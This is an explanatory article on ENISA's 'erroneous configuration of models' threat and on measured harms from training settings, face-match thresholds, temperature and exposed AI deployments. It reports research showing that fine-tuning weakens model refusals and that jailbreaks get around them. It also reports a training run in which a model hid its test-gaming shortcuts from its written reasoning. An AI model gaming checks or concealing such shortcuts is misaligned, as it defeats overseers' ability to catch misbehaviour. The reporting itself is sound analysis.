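# Erroneous configuration of machine-learning models as a threat in ENISA's AI taxonomy

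## What ENISA's entry says and where it sits in the taxonomy

The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) lists "erroneous configuration of models" as one of 74 threats to artificial intelligence (AI) systems in its December 2020 report, *AI Cybersecurity Challenges*. The list is the core of the report, which was ENISA's first attempt to set a common baseline for AI security. A working group from companies such as Airbus and Mastercard, universities and national authorities supported the drafting. ENISA placed the entry under "unintentional damage", its category for harm that people cause without meaning to.

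ENISA's entry on erroneous configuration is about people who use a model carelessly, for a goal or in a context that it does not suit. This is vaguer than wrong settings, which an engineer who reads only the title will probably expect.

A *model* is a mathematical procedure that turns input data into a new result, for example a photograph of a face into a name. Training fits the model's internal values to data, but people still have to choose many other values. A *hyperparameter* is a training setting that people or a search procedure choose because the model cannot learn it from the data. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the internal values. A *decision threshold* is the score above which a model's output counts as a "yes", such as a face match. *Temperature* controls how often a language model picks less likely words. *Deployment settings*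 for a running model include access rights, exposure to the internet, the routing of requests, and hardware and software options. MLOps is the practice and tools of building, deploying and maintaining machine-learning models. People who work in MLOps routinely work with all of these settings, and they usually use "misconfiguration" to mean a wrong value in one of them.

Security specialists sort harm by three properties: *confidentiality* (data stay secret), *integrity* (data and results stay correct) and *availability* (the system stays usable). *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a training chapter for data protection officers, extends integrity to accidental as well as malicious changes and adds that information has to remain reliable for its intended use. A model that nobody has tampered with can still fail this last condition if it is unreliable for the job it was given.

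ENISA also uses the word *threat* broadly. The definition in its *Big Data Threat Landscape and Good Practice Guide* (2016) covers anything that could harm an asset by disclosing, changing or destroying data or by making a service unavailable. This includes accidents, although the training chapter limits cybersecurity to deliberate interference.

### How ENISA built the list

ENISA first divides the life of an AI system into twelve phases. An organisation defines its business goal, collects data, explores it, cleans it, selects the features that matter, chooses a model, trains it, tunes it, perhaps adapts a model that someone else has trained, deploys the result, maintains it, and checks what it has done for the business. People make configuration choices in several of these phases. In the first, the organisation turns its purpose into a question and picks the type of model that can answer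 it. It chooses hyperparameters later, during tuning, where ENISA warns that trying every combination may not be feasible.

The agency then sorts assets, meaning anything that has value and therefore needs protection, into six groups: data, models, actors, processes, environment and tools, and artefacts. Models include hyperparameters, and processes include tuning and deployment. Actors are people and companies, from data scientists to cloud providers and end users. Artefacts include requirements documents, model architectures and access control lists, which record who may read or change a resource.

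The basic security properties that the assets should keep are confidentiality, integrity and availability. ENISA also considers authenticity, authorisation and non-repudiation (nobody can later deny having taken an action), and several properties it regards as more specific to AI: robustness, trustworthiness, safety, transparency, explainability, accountability and data protection. It marks each threat only against the basic three and derives the effects on the others by fixed rules.

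The agency then looked for threats by taking each asset, alone and in groups, and asking how it could fail to keep these properties. Mauri and Damiani (2022) describe such a procedure in detail in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*; Damiani had been a member of ENISA's working group. They borrow failure mode and effects analysis, a method with military and aerospace origins. The analyst lists an asset's functions, notes what each depends on, identifies defects that could impair it, and finally matches these failures to threats. Their suggested questions include what the asset must not do and how somebody could misuse it. An analyst who starts from failures will find accidents as readily as attacks, which helps explain why careless users and saboteurs appear in the same list.

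The finished taxonomy has eight categories:

- nefarious activity and abuse
- eavesdropping, interception and hijacking
- physical attacks
- unintentional damage
- failures or malfunctions
- outages
- disasters
- legal threats

ENISA defines unintentional damage as unintentional actions that destroy or harm property or injure people and result in "a failure or reduction in usefulness". Annex B of the report, which describes the threats one by one, has 96 rows because some threats appear in more than one category. Nefarious activity accounts for 39 of the rows, unintentional damage for 19 and failures or malfunctions for 15.

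### The wording of the entry

ENISA describes "Erroneous configuration of models" in three sentences. It says the threat arises when end users, "but also AI experts", use models "recklessly", without properly considering contextual factors that may not fit the phenomenon under analysis. A mismatch between the goal and the model may result in bias, discrimination or generally bad performance. ENISA attributes the threat mainly to a lack of expertise and of proper knowledge of how AI models operate. It lists integrity and availability as the properties at risk, and processes and actors as the affected assets.

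Suppose a bank buys a model that predicts which customers will answer an advertisement, and a manager then uses its scores to decide who gets a loan. Even if every setting is as the vendor intended, the scores are wrong for this purpose. If the advertisements appealed mainly to young people, older applicants lose out. The mistake was to use the model for loans, so changing a setting in the software would not fix it.

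Integrity suffers in such a case because the results are incorrect for the manager's purpose. ENISA does not explain the mark for availability. One clue is its definition of an outage, which covers a fall in quality below a required level as well as a complete stop. On that view, a model that performs badly enough is partly out of service for the people who depend on it.

The wider effects follow from these two marks. Under ENISA's rules, compromising both integrity and availability may reduce robustness, and compromising either may reduce safety. Compromised integrity may also reduce accountability, because it becomes harder to attribute verified actions to those responsible. For data protection, ENISA gives an example close to the discrimination in the entry, in which poor or biased input data lead an automated system to classify people wrongly and exclude them from services.

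These rules are coarse. Data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false training data, has the same marks for integrity and availability as accidental misuse of a model, so ENISA's method lists the same possible effects for both. An analyst can learn from the list that safety might be affected, but not how or how badly.

### Where the wrong settings went

None of the three sentences mentions a hyperparameter, a decision threshold or a deployment setting. The asset column also fits this narrow reading, but only weakly. ENISA did not mark the "models" group, which includes hyperparameters, but tuning and deployment are among the processes. Annex B mentions settings elsewhere, mainly in five other entries.

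| Entry | Category | What it covers | Properties marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous configuration of models | Unintentional damage | Careless use; mismatch of goal and model | Integrity, availability |
| Misconfiguration or mishandling of AI system | Unintentional damage | Accidental exposure of data or models; misconfiguration by mistake | Confidentiality |
| Compromise of model frameworks | Nefarious activity; unintentional damage; failures | Misconfigured software, firmware and hardware | Integrity, availability (integrity only under failures) |
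| Manipulation of model tuning | Nefarious activity | Hyperparameters | Integrity, availability |
| Lack of documentation | Failures | Unexplained choices of algorithm parameters | Integrity, availability |
| Poor resource planning | Failures | Storage, transmission speed, computing power and their settings | Integrity, availability |

"Misconfiguration or mishandling of AI system" has the title closest to everyday usage. It covers designers and developers who accidentally expose data or models or misconfigure a system. ENISA marks only confidentiality as affected, so the entry suits a database left open to the internet much better than a face-matching threshold set too low, which produces false matches but in itself discloses nothing. Under ENISA's rules, a threat to confidentiality alone does not count as a threat to safety.

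Model frameworks are the libraries, firmware and hardware that developers use to train and run a model. ENISA notes that these frameworks fail when misconfigured, and that heavy workloads often lead developers to run them in the cloud, which adds complexity. It does not specify which settings cause problems.

ENISA discusses hyperparameters most fully under "Manipulation of model tuning", which covers an adversary who alters them to influence the system's behaviour. ENISA writes that a hard-to-detect change of this sort would make an ideal insider attack. In the same entry, it also warns about accidental overfitting, where a model fits its training data so closely that it does poorly on new data, and warns that default hyperparameters may make it easier to transfer an attack from one model to another. A well-meaning developer can cause overfitting or leave the defaults in place, but the unintentional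 category has no counterpart to this entry.

The last two entries in the table cover conditions that cause wrong settings or let them go unnoticed. ENISA wants developers to justify and record their choice of algorithm parameters at every stage, and to disclose the alternatives they discarded, because errors are otherwise hard to trace. It also wants developers to tell users which computing resources to arrange and how to configure them to avoid failures.

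No row of Annex B lists decision thresholds or temperature. The only threshold in the asset annex is the minimum score a model must reach in testing, which is not a decision threshold.

ENISA had earlier used "misconfiguration" in its everyday sense. Its 2016 guide to big data listed misconfiguration under unintentional damage, alongside slips such as pressing the wrong button and the use of default passwords. The guide cited the Swiss security firm BinaryEdge, which had found tens of thousands of databases accessible without authentication. The AI taxonomy's entry, published four years later, has "configuration" in its title but is about judgement and expertise.

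ENISA's entry describes erroneous configuration narrowly, as a model that does not fit its goal or context. Most practitioners will understand the phrase to also include wrong hyperparameters, thresholds, sampling settings and deployment settings. An account of erroneous configuration has to cover both readings, which also overlap in practice. For example, a match threshold that works well for unlocking a phone may be far too lax for a police search among millions of faces. Someone who reused it for that search would be both choosing a wrong value and ignoring the context.

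### Overlaps and missing numbers

Ten of the nineteen entries under unintentional damage also appear, with the same names, under nefarious activity. ENISA sensibly explains that the same thing can happen by accident or by design, but its descriptions often do not follow this division. "Bias introduced by data owners" is listed as unintentional, but its description begins with owners who try to hide information for business reasons. "Compromise and limit AI results" has the same description in both categories, and it mentions engineers who tamper on purpose.

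The opposite mistake bears more directly on erroneous configuration. ENISA lists "Reduce effectiveness of AI/ML results" under nefarious activity, although the entry describes no malice. It covers users who apply AI services wrongly because they do not understand what the model can do, or who fail to see that a change in their process calls for maintenance or retraining. It is nearly the same threat as "Erroneous configuration of models", with the same properties and assets, and an analyst who searched only the accidental categories would miss it.

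The marks for security properties are also uneven. "Label manipulation or weak labelling" appears in three categories, with different marks in each: availability and integrity as an attack, availability alone as unintentional damage, and confidentiality and integrity as a malfunction. The text does not explain why an imprecise label should endanger confidentiality only in the last case. ENISA derives all the wider effects, including those on safety and accountability, from these marks, so any error in the marks carries through to them.

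The report does not estimate how likely any threat is, and it contains no incident count or worked example for erroneous configuration. The statement that lack of expertise is the main cause may well be right, but it is not based on incident data. ENISA drew on specifications, white papers and literature, and states that it did not try to evaluate the assumptions in them.

ENISA can answer criticism of the missing likelihoods and overlapping categories by pointing to the scope it set for the taxonomy. The taxonomy is sector-neutral, and ENISA leaves likelihood, impact and most of the work of finding actual vulnerabilities to later assessments of particular applications. At the launch, ENISA also called the report a baseline to support customised risk assessments and future standards, and promised controls for the threats it had identified. It followed with a report on securing machine-learning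 algorithms in December 2021. This scope is a fair reason to omit likelihoods, because the same mismatch between goal and model is a nuisance in a film recommender but dangerous in a hospital, and one figure for both would mean little. It is a weaker defence of the overlaps, because a baseline is most useful when two analysts classify the same mistake the same way.

Researchers have used the list much as ENISA intended. Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, built a tool with 72 diagram symbols based on ENISA's assets. The user draws a system, the tool suggests threats from ENISA's catalogue and two others, and the user decides which apply. ENISA does not give figures for the size or frequency of losses, so experts who know the system estimate the best and worst cases for each, and the tool runs 100,000 simulations on those estimates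 to quantify the remaining risk.

Nothing has fully replaced the 2020 framework. In *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI*, Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) still took their basic division of the field from the 2020 report. Writing as members of ENISA's advisory group, whose opinions do not bind the agency, they stressed the importance of standardised taxonomies within the EU and asked for a common risk management toolbox. The 2020 report had also ended with a call for an AI toolbox of concrete mitigation measures. More recently, ENISA (2026) has concentrated instead on how frontier AI models shorten the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation.

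## How wrong training settings, thresholds and sampling settings cause harm

ENISA did not quantify erroneous configuration, but researchers and testing laboratories have measured the effects of some settings. The best evidence concerns training settings, decision thresholds and temperature.

### Training settings

Training changes a model's internal values, its parameters, in many small steps. At each step the software runs the model on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that grows as the answers get worse. It then computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters the other way:

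θ(new) = θ(old) − η × ∇L(θ(old))

Here θ stands for the parameters, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, which scales the step. Suppose a model has a single parameter and its loss is θ², so the best value is 0 and the gradient is 2θ. Each step multiplies θ by 1 − 2η. If θ starts at 1, a learning rate of 0.1 gives 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51, which get steadily closer to 0. A rate of 1.1 gives −1.2, 1.44 and −1.73, because every step overshoots 0 and lands farther away.

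Engineers quickly notice a learning rate that is far too high because the loss shoots up. A rate that is only somewhat too high can damage something the model learned earlier, and the loss does not reveal this if the new examples do not cover it. This is a particular risk in fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset for a specific job. For example, companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and several research groups have found that fine-tuning weakens these refusals even when the new data are harmless.

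In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) tested whether poor training settings make fine-tuned models less safe. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model from Meta, on Dolly, a set of about 14,000 harmless instructions with answers. They then sent it harmful requests and counted a reply as unsafe if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. After ordinary fine-tuning, 15.96% of replies were unsafe. They then varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes through the data, and gradient accumulation, which combines the gradients of several batches before each step. The best combination cut unsafe replies to 4.62%, while the model's usefulness score rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10.

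Two other small models improved as well, but all three became worse at handling complex harmless prompts.

| Model | Unsafe replies, ordinary settings | Unsafe replies, tuned settings | Score on harmless prompts, ordinary → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 15.96% | 4.62% | 80.48 → 74.76 |
| Qwen 3B | 63.46% | 13.27% | 88.57 → 80.00 |
| Phi 3B | 49.04% | 18.27% | 82.86 → 77.62 |

Better settings also helped much less against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The Llama model's rate of unsafe replies to these prompts fell from 57.50% to 48.85%.

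Kim and colleagues explain the damage using a "safety basin", a region of parameter values around the original model in which the model still refuses unsafe requests. A high learning rate or a small batch can move the parameters out of this region. The region in which the model remains useful seems to be wider. When the team added random noise to the parameters, the refusals disappeared at a noise level that reduced usefulness only slightly. Keeping a running average of the parameters during training, which holds the model closer to its starting point, reduced unsafe replies to 2.70%.

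The choice of fine-tuning data matters as well as the settings. The same team found almost no unsafe replies after fine-tuning on another harmless dataset, ORCA. In the experiments in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), however, fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples disrupted the refusals of models that had previously refused every harmful request in the test. Selecting examples that conflicted less with the safety training lowered one model's rate of unsafe replies from 83.00% to 54.20%, which is still very high.

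The measurements are also unreliable. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models on five datasets. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single letter, and an automated judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Counting refusal phrases has the same weakness, since a garbled reply contains no refusal. Kim's team also had GPT-4o rate harm on a five-point scale, and the average fell from 1.594 to 1.338. Poor settings therefore probably cause part of the damage, but the drop from 16% to 5% does not reliably show how much they cause in other models.

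A developer can also reward the wrong thing in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the developer has to decide whether the score covers the reasoning or only the result.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn a good score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not work. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

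The model in Google's run mostly learned to mention its shortcuts less often rather than to take fewer of them. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shortcut-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Google's run was small and was not part of any production model. However, developers read a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and this mistake made the reasoning less useful for that purpose.

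### Decision thresholds

A face-matching system raises an alert when the similarity score of two photographs exceeds a set threshold. The *true positive rate* is the share of wanted people who trigger an alert, and the *false positive rate* is the share of everyone else who do. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

Suppose cameras scan 100,000 faces, of which 10 belong to wanted people.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
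|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 90% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| True alerts | 9 | 8 |
| False alerts | about 100 | about 10 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 8% | 44% |

At the lower threshold the system ignores 99.9% of innocent people, yet about eleven of every twelve alerts are wrong because innocent people far outnumber wanted ones. Raising the threshold removes about 90 false alerts but misses one more wanted person. If 10,000 of the 100,000 people were wanted, the lower threshold would produce 9,000 true alerts and only 90 false ones. Judging a threshold therefore requires knowing roughly how rare the target is.

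Real systems can have false positive rates far below 0.1%. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that rail police in London scanned more than 500,000 faces and got one false match. At a rate of 0.1%, there would have been about 500. The trial did not lead directly to any arrests.

British police use a different kind of search to identify people after a crime. An officer submits a photograph, perhaps from a security camera, and software compares it with about 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces make around 25,000 such searches a month. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of this software, which Cognitec makes. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs.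 It measured the false positive rate as the share of searches for people not in the database that returned at least one person scoring above the threshold.

| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, everyone | False positives, white women | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
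| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search with a Black woman's photograph was about 100 times as likely to produce a false match as one with a white woman's. Police might wrongly treat the falsely matched people in the database as suspects. At 0.90 the false matches disappeared, but a gap opened in true matches, with the software finding 98% for Asian subjects, 91% for white subjects and 87% for Black subjects. No threshold in the table gives equal results on both measures, although 0.85 comes fairly close.

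Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs had learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that gave a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, the number with a potential match would fall from about 14,000 to 3,500.

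Those numbers do not show who was right, because nobody has published how many of the lost leads were correct. In the laboratory's tests, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of true matches. The much larger drop in leads in practice may mean that many of them were false. It may also mean that blurred police images score lower than the volunteers' good photographs, in which case a high threshold discards many correct matches too. The laboratory notes that image quality may require a different threshold.

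The authorities refused to disclose the threshold in use, but the Home Office stated that, at the police setting, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's tests, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, so the police probably use a threshold at which false matches differ sharply between groups. The live database is also about a hundred times larger than the test one, which gives each search more chances to produce a false match.

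The Home Office says that, as a safeguard, a trained operator and an investigating officer must check every potential match and look for other evidence. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. But police inspectors found a year later that some investigators did not know that a match was a lead, not evidence (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026). In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on the results.

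Different software might have eased the dispute. The police database ran version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was current, and Cognitec told Biometric Update that upgrades had significantly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has bought a new algorithm, which it says police can use at settings without significant differences between groups. It also announced an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Whoever configures a new algorithm will need to choose the threshold again, because scores from different algorithms are not comparable. The laboratory considered thresholds of 50, 55 and 63 for another company's live system and found no significant differences between groups at 55 or 63 (*Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo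 4 live facial recognition*).

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition service, at its default threshold of 80%, to compare members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that 80% was suitable for everyday objects and that it recommended 99% for police work.

The Rekognition case fits ENISA's mismatch of goal and model well, because a police force that kept the default would be using a general-purpose setting for a search that can lead to an arrest. The British dispute over the threshold fits less well, because police chiefs knew about the bias and weighed it against lost leads. The investigators who mistook leads for evidence are a much closer match for the lack of expertise that ENISA blames, and a different threshold would not have corrected their mistake.

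### Temperature

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It gives each candidate a score, and the *softmax* formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of candidate i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all candidates. If the only candidates are two words whose scores differ by 4, the model picks the less likely word about 1.8% of the time at a temperature of 1, 6.5% of the time at 1.5, and about twice in a billion at 0.2. Over 20 such choices, the chance of picking the less likely word at least once rises to about 30% at a temperature of 1 and 74% at 1.5.

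Sampling settings that let a language model choose unlikely words may be harmless in a poem but can break a computer program. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, lists badly chosen sampling settings as CWE-1434. Researchers have studied one consequence in detail, which is that models recommend software packages that do not exist. Programmers routinely download packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, from public registries. An attacker can register the invented name and fill the package with malicious code, which the next programmer who follows the same advice will install.

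Spracklen and colleagues (2024) tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 in two programming languages. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a later re-test, reports that their study covered 576,000 pieces of generated code and found average rates of invented packages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) recounts that lower temperatures led to fewer invented packages.

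Newer measurements do not clearly confirm that effect. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined 48,494 package recommendations for the programming language Rust and found that 22.23% were for packages that did not exist. The researchers expected more of these at higher temperatures but found no statistically significant effect between 0 and 2 (p = 0.49). The test compared only four models at five temperatures, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

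The softmax formula suggests why lowering the temperature might have only a small effect. A lower temperature favours the word with the highest score, which can be wrong. If an invented name scores 4 points above the real one, a model at a temperature of 0.2 chooses the invented name practically every time. An attacker would benefit from that consistency, because a name that comes up repeatedly is worth registering.

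Low temperatures can also make a model repeat other errors. *Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs* (2025) found that 36.4% of ChatGPT's answers worked at a temperature of 0 and 37.7% at 2, a negligible difference. Over repeated attempts, however, ChatGPT produced at least one working answer for more of the tasks at high temperatures. At low temperatures, it sometimes failed the same easy task repeatedly.

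The choice of model and programming language seems to affect the rate of invented packages more than temperature does, so lowering the temperature alone probably won't solve the problem. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers eight models and four languages. One DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters invented 12.6% of its packages in Python but 44.8% in Rust. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same family by 16 to 21 percentage points.

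### Why these errors escape notice

Software usually accepts a badly chosen learning rate, threshold or temperature. The system keeps running and returns results in the usual format, so an operator who watches only for crashes and slow responses will see nothing wrong.

Quality checks can miss the problem too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that developers typically choose training settings by how well the model performs its new task. Such a test does not include harmful requests. In one pair of results, Kim and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on Alpaca, another harmless dataset. The model with ordinary settings scored 4.98 for usefulness, and 18.46% of its replies were unsafe. The model with tuned settings scored 4.67, and 8.08% of its replies were unsafe. A developer who looked only at usefulness would have picked the less safe model.

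An average error rate can hide harm to particular groups. At a threshold of 0.80, the police software had an overall false positive rate of 2.7%, but the rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The laboratory had deliberately recruited a diverse group of volunteers. If the volunteers had matched the ethnic mix of England and Wales, the overall rate would have been only about 0.7%, and a tester might have seen no reason to look further.

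Even after testers find such an error, the people who could act on it may not hear of it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, more than a year after police chiefs did, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

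## How wrong deployment settings cause harm: incidents and measurements

Wrong deployment settings cause harm in two main ways. Some let outsiders access data, models or computing power. Others make a sound model give wrong answers or no answers at all.

### The link that exposed 38 terabytes

In July 2020 AI researchers at Microsoft published image-recognition models on GitHub, with a link to download the files from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which gives anyone who has the link access to a storage account. Whoever creates a token chooses what it covers, what its holders may do and when it expires. *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, by the security company Wiz, later reported that all three settings were far too permissive.

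| Setting | What a public download needs | What the researchers set |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The model files | The entire storage account |
| Permission | Reading | Full control, including deleting and overwriting |
| Expiry | A date that prompts a regular review | October 2021, later extended to October 2051 |

The account also held 38 terabytes of private files, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. Because the link gave full control, an outsider could also have deleted files or replaced the public models with tampered ones. ENISA lists only confidentiality as affected by "Misconfiguration or mishandling of AI system", but this link also put integrity and availability at risk.

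The link worked for almost three years. It first expired on 5 October 2021, which was a chance to check what it covered, but somebody extended it by thirty years the next day. Anyone who inspected the storage account would have thought it was private. Azure had no record of the link's token, because the user's own browser creates tokens of this type.

Wiz found the link while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage and reported it on 22 June 2023. Microsoft revoked the link two days later. Microsoft (2023) said the link had exposed no customer data. It also admitted that its own scans had already detected the link, but it had wrongly dismissed the finding as a false alarm.

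Microsoft and Wiz disagree about the cause. Microsoft sees no flaw in the token feature and says that users have to handle tokens as carefully as passwords. Wiz blames the feature, because tokens can last indefinitely and administrators cannot see which ones exist. Revoking one of these tokens also means replacing the account's key, which cancels every other token signed with it. Both explanations are probably right, because the researchers chose the wrong settings and the feature's design made the mistake hard to notice.

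### Ray: is the default at fault, or the deployer?

A similar dispute has gone on since 2023 over Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI workloads across a cluster of computers. Ray runs whatever code its users send it. Until late 2025 it had no built-in authentication, so anyone who could reach a cluster over the network could run code on it.

In November 2023, security researchers published five vulnerability reports about Ray. Its maker, Anyscale, replied in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that it had fixed four of the problems. The fifth report concerned Ray's lack of authentication, which Anyscale did not consider a vulnerability "or even a bug". It argued that Ray exists to run its users' code, so users must put the protection around the cluster by keeping untrusted machines off the network. It also feared that users would rely too much on a login. Still, it accepted that "reasonable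 minds can differ" and promised to add authentication as an extra layer. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists the missing authentication as *CVE-2023-48022* and labels it "Disputed".

Criminals had meanwhile begun to break into Ray clusters. In March 2024 Anyscale described the affected clusters as "misconfigured" and released a tool that let users check whether theirs were exposed. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) of Oligo, the security company that had reported the attacks, put more of the blame on Ray's design. They argue that users often ignore the warning to keep Ray on a controlled network. In November 2025 they counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand when they first investigated. Some of these are honeypots, decoys that researchers use to study attackers, and they confirmed only a portion of the rest as vulnerable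 or already compromised.

Anyscale added authentication that same month. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) presented it as a step towards software that is secure by default, but in version 2.52.0, the first to include it, authentication was off by default. The security firm VulnCheck registered this as an insecure default with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Six days later, VulnCheck withdrew the entry at MITRE's request because, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), it did not identify a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model and conflicted with the 2023 entry. By that reasoning, a vendor can largely determine whether a missing safeguard counts as a vulnerability by stating where its product is safe to use.

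Anyscale has since reversed the default. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns authentication on for clusters on a single machine and version 2.61 for all clusters. Each machine then needs the cluster's shared secret token to join. Ray's launcher creates the token and copies it to each machine automatically, but people who set up a cluster by hand have to do both themselves. The drawback is that a forgotten token now stops a cluster that would previously have run, but the operator sees an error message at once, whereas nothing alerts the operator to an open cluster.

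Operators made the immediate mistake by putting clusters on the open internet against Anyscale's warnings, but Ray's default of no authentication seems to deserve more of the blame than Anyscale first accepted. Without authentication, a stranger who finds an exposed cluster can take it over without needing a token. Anyscale could change the default once for all future users, but a warning has to reach every operator separately. The number of exposed servers rose despite two years of warnings, although wider use of Ray may explain part of the rise. A login cannot replace a well-isolated network, and in August 2026 Anyscale advised users to have both.

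### How many model servers are open

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, measured exposure across 15 programs for running language models and related tools. They searched FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and by 20 April 2025 had found 320,102 publicly reachable services. They then sampled services from 13 of the programs, sent them requests without logging in, and recorded which ones responded.

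| Program | Services found | Sample | Responded without a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 384 | 80.5% |
| Open WebUI | 37,242 | 381 | 0.5% |
| Jupyter Notebook | 24,531 | 379 | 14.0% |
| ComfyUI | 15,219 | 375 | 11.2% |
| vLLM | 6,077 | 362 | 2.8% |
| Llamafile | 39 | 36 | 80.6% |

Applying each program's response rate to all of its services gives about 133,000 that would respond to a stranger. About 94% of those run Ollama, which lets people run language models on their own computers. In the Ollama sample, 57% of the services responded to requests to generate text, so outsiders could use the owner's computing power for free, and 28% responded at the address for deleting models.

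The differences between programs are some evidence that defaults matter. Ollama does not require a login by default, and user carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the more than hundredfold gap between it and Open WebUI. But the comparison is not entirely fair because, as Hou and colleagues point out, some programs may expose only a web page to the internet, with nothing behind it that a stranger's request could reach.

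The totals are also less reliable than they look. One domain name accounted for 6,206 services on just two internet addresses, so there are far fewer operators than services. Some operators may also have opened their servers on purpose. The totals also depend heavily on the search terms. Hou and colleagues found only 365 services running Ray Serve, the part of Ray that delivers a model's answers, while Lumelsky and Elbaz found hundreds of thousands of Ray's control pages seven months later.

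More than 40% of all the services found, including those that require a login, accepted unencrypted connections, whose traffic an eavesdropper can read or alter. None of these numbers measures how often outsiders used an open server or what share of AI incidents comes from wrong settings.

### Sound models with wrong output

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. The company traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models (McAllister, 2025, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*).

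| Fault | Began | Fixed | Models affected | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | 4–18 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% at the peak |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | 2 September | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | No figure given |
| Compiler fault | 25–26 August | 4–12 September | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 | No figure given |

The routing error sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4, which could take in up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. On 29 August, a routine change to how requests were spread across servers sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, as InfoQ reported in *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). About 30% of the people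 using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others.

The misconfigured servers used TPUs, Google's AI chips. A wrong setting caused an error in a feature meant to speed up text generation, and the system sometimes gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear. Replies to English prompts occasionally contained Thai or Chinese characters or code with obvious syntax errors.

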